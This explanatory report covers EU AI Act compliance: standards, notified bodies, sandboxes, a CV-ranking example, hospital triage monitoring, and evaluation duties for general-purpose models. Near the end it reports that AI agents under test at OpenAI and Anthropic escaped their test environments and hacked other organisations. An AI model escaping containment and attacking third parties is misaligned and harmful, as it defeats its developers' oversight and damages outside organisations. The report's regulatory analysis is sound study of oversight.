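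These fines are maximums, and authorities must consider factors such as how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional and whether the company reported it. They can also order a company to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. For a company with one product, a withdrawal could cost much more than the fine.

### The missing standards

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The provider may choose not to follow the standard, but then it must describe in the technical file how it met each requirement.

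According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The only harmonised standard available so far is EN 18286, on quality management.

Different sources give different dates for EN 18286 because publication had two steps. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity depends on that citation, so a provider that bought the standard in August could use it as guidance but could not yet claim the presumption.

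CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) seems to overstate the standard's effect when it says that "this standard changes everything". The standard covers the management system that Article 17 requires, so it should help a company decide who approves a test plan or how to control versions of a document. It leaves subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging to other standards. Judging by its scope, EN 18286 won't specify how many qualified applicants a hiring vendor's program may reject, or how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

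The first two paragraphs of Article 40, which govern the standard's legal effect, don't quite match, though the lawmakers' intention is fairly clear. The first paragraph applies the presumption of conformity to the technical requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, but not to Article 17. A sentence that the Omnibus added to the second paragraph implies that standards can also give a presumption for providers' other obligations.

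EN 18286 doesn't cover the technical requirements, so a biometric provider can't yet use standards to avoid a notified body, and neither can a manufacturer whose product law offers that option.

The Commission could fill the gap by writing common specifications, which give the same presumption. The missed deadlines seem to satisfy one condition for doing so. Another condition is that no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable period, which the Commission may find hard to argue while drafting continues. The Act also lists standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns" as a possible ground for action, which could matter if the eventual standards barely cover discrimination.

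### The shortage of notified bodies

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that designation started slowly. The Commission must publish a list of these bodies and the activities each may carry out.

A country must appoint a notifying authority before that authority can designate bodies to assess AI. The deadline for these appointments was 2 August 2025, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of them, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Authorities must also use a list of codes to specify which types of AI a body may assess, and that list came only with the Omnibus in July 2026.

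Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, had also warned that too few organisations were available to review AI devices and that this could hinder the Act. Team-NB's members have a stake in the warning because they would benefit from an easier path to designation, but it is consistent with lawmakers' own reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

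To speed up designation, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products apply once for designation under both the product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for this. In the meantime, these bodies can assess AI in those products if their national authority has already checked them against certain requirements of the Act.

This temporary arrangement may end before the duties for AI in products begin. A recital describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, while Article 43 requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The duties begin six months after that date. It isn't clear whether a body that has applied on time can keep assessing products while it waits for a decision.

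### Testing under official supervision

Providers can get some official feedback before sale through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which they develop and test a system under an authority's supervision. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises.

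The company and the authority agree on a plan for the tests. Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results, which the company can use in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies and inspectors must take the report "positively into account", but it isn't a certificate. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, though it remains liable for harm to other people. The exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority agree.

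Small companies can normally take part for free, which makes sandboxes attractive to a start-up that makes hiring tools. But the start-up couldn't use the permission to reuse personal data that people gave for another purpose, because that covers only certain public-interest projects in areas such as health, energy and transport.

A provider can also test a system on real people outside a sandbox. This is useful because a provider can't learn from old applications how recruiters will react to a ranking. Article 60 allows these tests for systems with listed uses and, since the Omnibus, for AI in products under Section A of Annex I. The provider must send a plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence.

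The trial can last six months and can be extended once for up to another six. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can inspect the trial without notice, and the provider must report the final outcomes to it.

These safeguards protect participants but may distort the results. If applicants with unusual careers are less willing to take part, the trial will include too few of the people a CV program is most likely to misjudge. Before relying on the figures, a provider would need to compare those who agreed with those who refused.

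A separate rule, Article 60a, lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in products in Section B of Annex I, which now include machinery. A country that permits them must adopt a framework with a compulsory test plan and most of the safeguards in Article 60. A robot maker may therefore be able to run such a trial in some member states but not in others.

### One CV-ranking product from start to finish

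Suppose a firm with 30 employees and a turnover of €6 million wants to sell CV-ranking software from January 2028, just after the duties for listed uses begin. The software evaluates job applicants individually, so it is high-risk and the exemption doesn't apply.

The firm decides in advance that the program may reject at most 10% of qualified applicants, and that the rejection rates for qualified men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Recruiters go through old applications and identify 700 qualified men and 500 qualified women. The program rejects 49 of these men (7%) and 65 of these women (13%). The overall rate of 9.5% is within the first limit, but the 6-point gap exceeds the second.

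The engineers find that the program marks people down for career breaks and fix this. In a second test, with new applications from the same numbers of qualified men and women, the program rejects 56 men (8%) and 50 women (10%). The overall rejection rate is 8.8% and the gap is 2 percentage points, so the program passes on both measures.

However, with samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 5.3 points. A notified body might have asked for a larger test. The firm's own compliance officer could also ask for one, but may be reluctant to delay the launch.

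| Step | What the firm does | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decides that the program is high-risk | Nothing |
| Quality management | Sets up procedures, perhaps following EN 18286 | Nothing |
| Tests | Tests twice and corrects the fault | Nothing, unless it uses a sandbox or a real-world trial |
| Technical file | Includes both sets of test reports | Nothing |
| Internal control | Checks its procedures, its file and its development process | Nothing |
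| Declaration and CE marking | A named person signs, and the firm adds the mark | Customers can see the mark |
| Registration | Submits the database entry | The public can read the entry, the declaration and the instructions |
| Sale | Supplies the program with its instructions | Employers see the expected accuracy, and group figures if the firm considers them appropriate |
| Official request | Gives an authority the file | The authority sees both tests and can ask for the data |

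No outsider has to look at the evidence before the launch. The public might learn from the instructions that the program rejects about 9% of qualified applicants. But the first test, which showed women faring much worse than men, stays in the firm's file. An authority may ask for that file until January 2038, but might never do so.

### Should providers assess themselves?

The main objection to self-assessment is that the provider has an interest in passing. The hiring firm chose the thresholds, the sample size and the recruiters who decided which applicants were qualified. It could make each choice honestly and still favour an earlier launch. If it had allowed a 7-point gap at the beginning, the first version would have passed.

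Penalties may not fully correct this incentive. The firm's maximum fine for breaching its main obligations is €180,000. If it thought there was a 5% chance of being caught and fined the full amount, the expected fine would be €9,000, possibly less than the cost of a second round of tests. The chance of detection could well be low, because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether the software made a mistake and so have little reason to complain.

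One argument for self-assessment is that an outside assessment adds fees and delay on top of the tests themselves, which would be hardest on small firms. There might also be too few assessors. As a hypothetical example, if 20 notified bodies could each review 50 hiring systems a year, they would take five years to review 5,000. A shortage like this could keep even well-tested products off the market.

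Supporters can also point out that notified bodies aren't entirely independent, since the provider generally chooses and pays them. Internal control leaves responsibility with the company that knows the system best, and a named person has to sign for the result. A later inspector can examine all the test reports, as well as evidence from actual use, which no assessor has before the first sale.

The shortage of assessors is a good reason to allow self-assessment now, but that reason will weaken as countries designate more of them. Later inspection can justify self-assessment only if authorities have enough staff and actually ask for files. Many countries were late even in naming their authorities, so relying on inspection in the first few years would be optimistic. Self-assessment looks more defensible as a temporary arrangement than as a permanent one for hiring and credit, where people can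 rarely see why a program rejected them.

The Act already lets the Commission move any of the other seven areas to the notified-body procedure, or to parts of it, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough assessors are available. For example, the Commission could require a notified body to review the test reports for hiring tools without also auditing each vendor's quality management system.

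## EU duties at first use and after deployment

A conformity assessment takes place before sale, so it can't cover how a particular buyer uses a system or how the system changes later. The Act addresses these through duties on deployers and monitoring by the provider. Suppose a public hospital buys a triage tool that sorts emergency patients into urgent and non-urgent, and that the tool, unlike much clinical software, isn't a medical device. It is still high-risk because emergency triage is a listed use.

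### The deployer's assessment before first use

Some deployers must write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system with a listed use. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 27* names public bodies, private entities that provide public services such as healthcare or education, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A private bank must therefore write an assessment for software that scores loan applicants, but not for software that ranks its own job applicants.

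Critical infrastructure systems are exempt from the assessment, even if a public body runs them, and so are systems that are high-risk only because of product law. The hospital must therefore write an assessment for its triage tool but not for a surgical robot. Exempting the robot seems reasonable, but the same exemption covers diagnostic software that works less well on dark skin, where an analysis of who might be harmed would be useful.

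The hospital must describe the admissions process in which nurses will use the triage tool, including how long and how often they will use it. It must identify the groups of patients likely to be affected and the specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain how staff will oversee the tool and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain.

The hospital does not have to test the tool. It must take account of the information the vendor supplies, but if the instructions give no miss rate for older patients, the hospital can write in its assessment that these patients may wait too long, and it does not have to find out how often this happens. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the vendor. It must update the assessment if any part goes out of date.

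The hospital then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template that the AI Office has to develop. It doesn't need the authority's approval to start using the tool. Deployers that are public authorities, unlike banks, must also register their use in the EU database with a summary of the findings, so the public will usually be able to read about a public hospital's assessment.

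Many of these deployers already write a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under the original Act, the new assessment was meant to "complement" the older one. The European Union's 2026 amendments let a deployer refer to or copy in relevant sections of its data protection assessment if those sections already meet a requirement of Article 27. This should save the hospital some duplication, since both documents cover risks to people's rights, but it doesn't add any evidence about how the tool performs.

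The penalty for skipping the assessment is also uncertain. The Act's main list of fines covers breaches of a deployer's general duties under Article 26 but not breaches of Article 27, so the consequences depend mostly on national law.

Public bodies may be free to do more than Article 27 requires. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that the article sets a minimum, whereas the provider's duties are uniform across the EU. On this view, a public authority can carry out a deeper assessment or decide not to use a system at all, and the provider can't challenge that decision under the EU's internal-market rules. If the argument is right, a public hospital could insist on running the tool on 1,000 of its own past patients before letting nurses use it. No court has tested the argument yet, but it fits the text of Article 27, which lists what an assessment must contain and doesn't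 limit what deployers may add.

### Monitoring a system in use

Article 26 imposes duties on all deployers of high-risk systems, including the private employers that do not have to carry out an impact assessment. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

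Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so how much monitoring they must do depends on what the vendor writes. If the instructions require a hospital to compare the tool's decisions with patients' final diagnoses every quarter, the hospital must do so. If they only require staff to watch for unusual results, the hospital could comply for years without calculating an error rate. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority.

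The provider has a broader duty under Article 72. It must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must be written before the first sale.

Lawmakers originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), this gives providers more flexibility to design a system that suits their organisation. The change will probably also make results harder to compare,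 because two vendors of triage tools could measure different errors at different intervals.

Monitoring could produce better evidence than any test before sale, since it covers real patients and staff. But some errors are much easier to see than others. The hospital will notice if a patient whom the tool marked non-urgent collapses in the waiting room, but it may never hear about one who gives up waiting, goes home and is treated elsewhere.

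### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to:

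- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of infrastructure. If a patient dies after the tool marks them non-urgent, the hospital must immediately tell the vendor and then the authority, and the vendor must investigate and report.

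The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), asks for the dates when the company detected the incident and realised it was reportable. An authority could use these to check for delay. Providers may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. It is unclear whether this rule prohibits a scheduled update, which isn't part of an investigation but could overwrite the version that failed.

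Discrimination can count as a serious incident, but a single case seldom reveals it. One patient's long wait looks like an ordinary mistake, and only a comparison of many patients could show that the tool disadvantages an ethnic group. Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 explicitly requires the hospital to make that comparison.

The Act requires less incident reporting where other laws already require it. For medical devices and AI in financial services, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the provider reports to that office, which passes the information to a national authority.

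The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and these articles are in a different chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so there are probably no high-risk systems for the duties to cover until those rules apply.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

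Suppose the vendor tested its tool on 1,000 urgent patients before sale, and the tool wrongly marked 40 of them (4%) as non-urgent. It missed 24 of the 800 patients under 75 (3%) and 16 of the 200 older patients (8%). Two years later, the hospital retrains the tool on its own records and tests it on 1,000 new urgent patients with the same age split. The overall miss rate is still 4%, but the tool now misses 16 of the patients under 75 (2%) and 24 of the older patients (12%).

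The hospital needs a new conformity assessment if the retraining is a substantial modification, which means that the vendor didn't plan for it in its own assessment and that it changes the tool's purpose or affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements. The retraining doesn't change the purpose here. It probably does affect compliance if the vendor set a limit of 10% for every age group in its file. If the vendor set only an overall limit of 5%, the hospital could argue that it doesn't.

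The hospital may not know whether the tool has become worse for older patients. With 200 of them in each test, a rise from 8% to 12% could easily be chance, but with 1,000 the rise would fairly clearly be real. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected", while a recital uses the wider phrase "may affect". Under the recital's wording, retraining without a reliable test looks risky because the hospital couldn't rule out an effect.

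If the change is substantial, the hospital becomes the provider of the retrained version and needs its own technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment, even if no other hospital uses that version. It may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, cites the Commission's general guide on product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. After retraining, though, it is hard to be sure that any part of the tool's accuracy is unaffected.

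The vendor is no longer the provider of the hospital's version, but it must still help the hospital. The 2026 amendments specify that it must share sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing where relevant. They also made refusal punishable by the Act's larger fines. A vendor can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception doesn't seem to cover the triage vendor, because its tool was high-risk from the start.

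A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as setting up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients. Schnurr describes a harder case, in which a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees and some human resources staff use it to compare job candidates. It is unclear whether the company has become the provider of a hiring tool, because nobody decided to deploy one.

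### Changes planned in advance

The Act allows for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The triage vendor could plan to retrain the tool quarterly on the same kinds of patient data, set limits on the miss rate, and return to the previous version if the tool exceeds them.

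Whether anyone checks fairness after an update therefore depends heavily on the limits in that plan. The hospital's retrained tool would be outside a plan with a 10% limit for each age group, but inside one with only the overall 5% limit. In the second case, the wider gap between age groups wouldn't by itself lead to a new assessment. The vendor would still have to monitor compliance, but against a plan that sets no limits for age groups.

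Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the beginning, because the provider has to show that the tool stays compliant across the whole range of planned changes, but it lets customers update the tool without becoming providers themselves.

Ordinary changes outside such a plan are hard to classify. Schnurr thinks a retailer probably makes a substantial modification if it extends a tool for ranking outside applicants to internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. It is less clear whether using the tool for more kinds of job, retraining it on the past year's applications or lowering the score needed for the shortlist would count as one. Lowering the score can change who gets an interview even though the code and training data stay the same.

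Schnurr wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and don't count, and to leave routine updates outside the regime. CERRE, the think tank behind the paper, lists Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among the members that gave support or input to the series, and such companies would benefit from a narrow definition. The main problem with the proposal, which Schnurr also raises, is that small updates add up. Ten updates that each raise the miss rate by 0.3 percentage points would take it from 4% to 7%, although none looks important alone. Schnurr suggests periodically checking the combined effect, which seems worth the extra work for a triage tool.

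### Whether it is still the same system

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) distinguishes whether a system remains the same over time from whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same. The Act addresses the first question through the concept of substantial modification, but sets no measured threshold for it. For systems that are high-risk because of a listed use, Ferrario finds no test in the Act for the second question.

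Ferrario illustrates the first question with a triage system whose provider retrains it every night for about a month during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

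Under Ferrario's test, a system stays the same if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and its overall level of performance against those commitments. The new fairness constraints and explanations change the commitments, so this would be a new system unless the provider had planned for them. Ferrario proposes combining the performance measurements into one overall level, expressed as one of a few broad bands. A drop into a lower band would prompt a reassessment, but small fluctuations would not.

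This would make decisions easier to audit, but a combined score can hide the changes that matter most for fairness. If the retrained tool became more robust but missed more cases among older patients, its score might stay in the same band. The provider would also choose the weights, as Ferrario acknowledges. Separate limits for each group would be cruder, but the provider could less easily offset worse results for one group with improvements elsewhere.

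The second question matters when evidence from one place has to support a decision in another. In Ferrario's example, the provider has licensed the triage system to twelve institutions. If each retrains its own copy, a test at one may provide little evidence about the other eleven, and it is unclear whether a serious incident at one should lead to corrections at all of them. Medical-device law addresses part of this problem by letting a manufacturer use another device's clinical data if it can show that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar. Ferrario considers even that standard too vague for AI.

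The Omnibus, which came after Ferrario's paper, made this gap more important. Its exemption for older systems covers later copies of the same "type and model" as long as the design stays unchanged. A vendor that sells a slightly different triage tool to each hospital will have to decide which versions count as the same model, and the recital that explains the exemption contains no guidance on how to do so.

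An evaluation can also become unreliable when the system it describes hasn't changed. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one tool estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first tool's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan, the second tool may receive scores unlike those in its own tests. Its alarms could then become less accurate, making its existing test report unreliable.

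A hospital that wants to rely on a 2028 report in 2030 would need to know which version the vendor tested, on which patients and with what inputs from other systems. It could also run every new version on a fixed set of past cases to see what an update had changed. It would also need recent cases to find out whether its patients had changed.

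## Evaluation rules for the most capable general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose when its developer releases it. The AI Act therefore regulates these models in a separate chapter, whose duties have applied to model providers since 2 August 2025. A company that builds such a model into a hiring tool takes on the high-risk duties for that tool.

### What every model provider must document

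Article 53 requires a provider to draw up technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The provider must keep it current and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the origin of the training data and the computing power used. Where applicable, the provider must also describe how it looked for identifiable biases in the data.

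Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* notes. They must explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to give these explanations or prepare the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

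The Act requires providers to evaluate only the most capable general-purpose models. For other general-purpose models, Article 53 mostly requires providers to document whatever evaluation they did, and it doesn't name any test they must run. A developer that ran four benchmarks must record those results, but if it never checked whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, it has no result to record for that.

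### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

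The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Computing power is easy to estimate before training ends, when nobody can yet measure the model's capabilities. But it is a crude proxy for them, and a fixed threshold covers more models every year. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to update it. A higher threshold would spare companies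 whose models are well behind the best, but the Commission would have to rely more on its power to designate models individually.

### What Article 55 adds

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out in full. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
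- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, marketing or use;
- document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The provider must document the adversarial testing, and a second part of Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline for the evaluation. Under a recital, the provider should evaluate the model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but recitals aren't binding.

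The article also doesn't specify which dangers to test for or what test results would rule out releasing a model. The Commission left those details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is the most detailed official account of how to comply.

### The Code's procedure before release

A company that signs the chapter starts by writing a framework, a standing document that explains how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before marketing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

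The company then identifies the risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four that it must consider for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also consider whether the model creates other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

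Next, the company gathers evidence from sources such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts, and from evaluations of the model. These evaluations can include question sets, simulated tasks, adversarial testing and experiments that measure how much the model helps people do something dangerous. They must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed list of questions can't reveal behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

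Finally, the company compares the evidence with the limits it set in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these limits are measurable tiers of capability, with a safety margin. Suppose a company has its model attempt 40 simulated attacks on computer networks. Its framework treats 20 successes as the start of a dangerous tier and sets a margin of 4, so a score of 16 is too high. The model succeeds 15 times and passes. An outside tester then gives it better software tools, and it succeeds 17 times. The company would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before release.

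The example shows that a model's measured capability depends on the effort put into testing it. A developer that uses poor tools will underestimate what its model can do, so the Code directs companies to allow for such underestimates in the margin. But the company still chooses the tasks, the tiers and the size of the margin, much as the provider of a high-risk system chooses its own thresholds. The Code goes further than Article 9 in requiring the company to justify those choices to a regulator, which receives them without having to ask.

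### How far the Code covers discrimination

The Code's wider list of risks includes risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a company must consider discrimination. But because discrimination isn't one of the four compulsory risks, the company has to run evaluations for it only if it concludes that the risk is systemic.

A company could often avoid that conclusion. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and that can spread widely through the products built on them. If a language model ranks CVs with foreign names too low, that bias could easily spread widely, because hundreds of hiring tools might use the model. But much weaker models show the same bias, so a developer could reasonably argue that the risk is serious but not specific to high-impact capabilities.

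This leaves a gap between the two parts of the Act. The model's developer may never test for discrimination. The hiring vendor must test its own product from December 2027, but it can't easily correct a bias in the developer's model. The vendor can ask about the model's limits, but Article 53 doesn't require the developer to produce evidence it doesn't have.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

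The company reports its assessment to the AI Office in a document called a Model Report. Besides describing the model and its intended behaviour, the report must contain:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test;
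- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards in place and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers.

Requiring five random samples is sensible. A score such as 15 out of 40 is hard to interpret if readers can't see whether the model failed because the tasks were too hard or because the test software crashed. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five aren't enough.

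The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the company assesses the model before release. The Office doesn't approve models and may not examine the report until after release. If it considers a company to be acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that the company sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. A developer that released a model on Monday 1 March 2027 could then send the full test results on 22 March, after three weeks of public use.

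The company must update the report if the report's justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or somebody has found a better way to test it. For its most capable models, the company must normally send an update every six months. If a deliberate change to a model calls for an update, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

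The public sees much less. Under the Code, companies promise to publish summarised reports only "as necessary", although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes publication as a requirement and a significant improvement on current practice. The summaries describe results and safeguards at a high level, so an outside researcher probably could not detect a small error in a score.

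### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must normally have qualified, independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that the model is as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if it couldn't secure any after reasonable efforts. It must justify either exception in its Model Report.

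The second exception could apply widely, because few organisations can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and many of them already work with the leading developers. The AI Office is still developing its requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to a European Commission call for workshop participants. Until it finishes, companies have considerable freedom to decide who counts as qualified.

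After a model's release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. A signatory may not retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms could be as useful as the tests before release, because independent researchers can investigate questions that the developer would rather avoid.

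### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

Under Article 55, a company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, therefore has the same duty as OpenAI to evaluate a model with systemic risk, but it can propose its own method.

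Signing the code doesn't give a presumption of conformity either. Article 55 reserves that for compliance with European harmonised standards, and lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard exists. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states in its first objective that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company with the presumption is treated as compliant unless an authority shows otherwise. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, but the Commission can still find that its evaluations were too weak.

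### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for the main high-risk duties, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

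The European Commission can also test a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider can't see what the inspectors are testing, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months.

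In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest the EU has come to a power to block a release, but the Commission has to act on its own initiative and may have little time if it first learns of the model on release day.

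Staffing may limit the Commission more than its legal powers do. The Next Web reported in the summer that the unit responsible had 36 people. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for AI safety. The Code's lead drafters had recommended 100. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 outside experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

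In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Two of these subjects closely match duties under the Code, so the requests cover the ordinary evaluation process as well as the incidents.

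The Commission could open formal proceedings next. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It hasn't announced any finding that either company broke the Act.

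### Does the research exemption cover tests before release?

Any case against the two companies will have to deal with Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers quoted in October took the natural reading that the Act doesn't yet apply to a lab's testing of an unreleased model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the Act's reach over escaped models as an open question.

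A practical argument also supports this reading. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and a lab might run fewer difficult tests if it risked a fine whenever one went wrong.

The opposing argument starts with Article 55, which covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its marketing and use. That word would add little if nothing before release counted, though it could still cover further training of a model already on sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc. The Code partly supports this view. Its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before marketing, and promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. However, the Code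 is voluntary and can't extend the scope of the Act.

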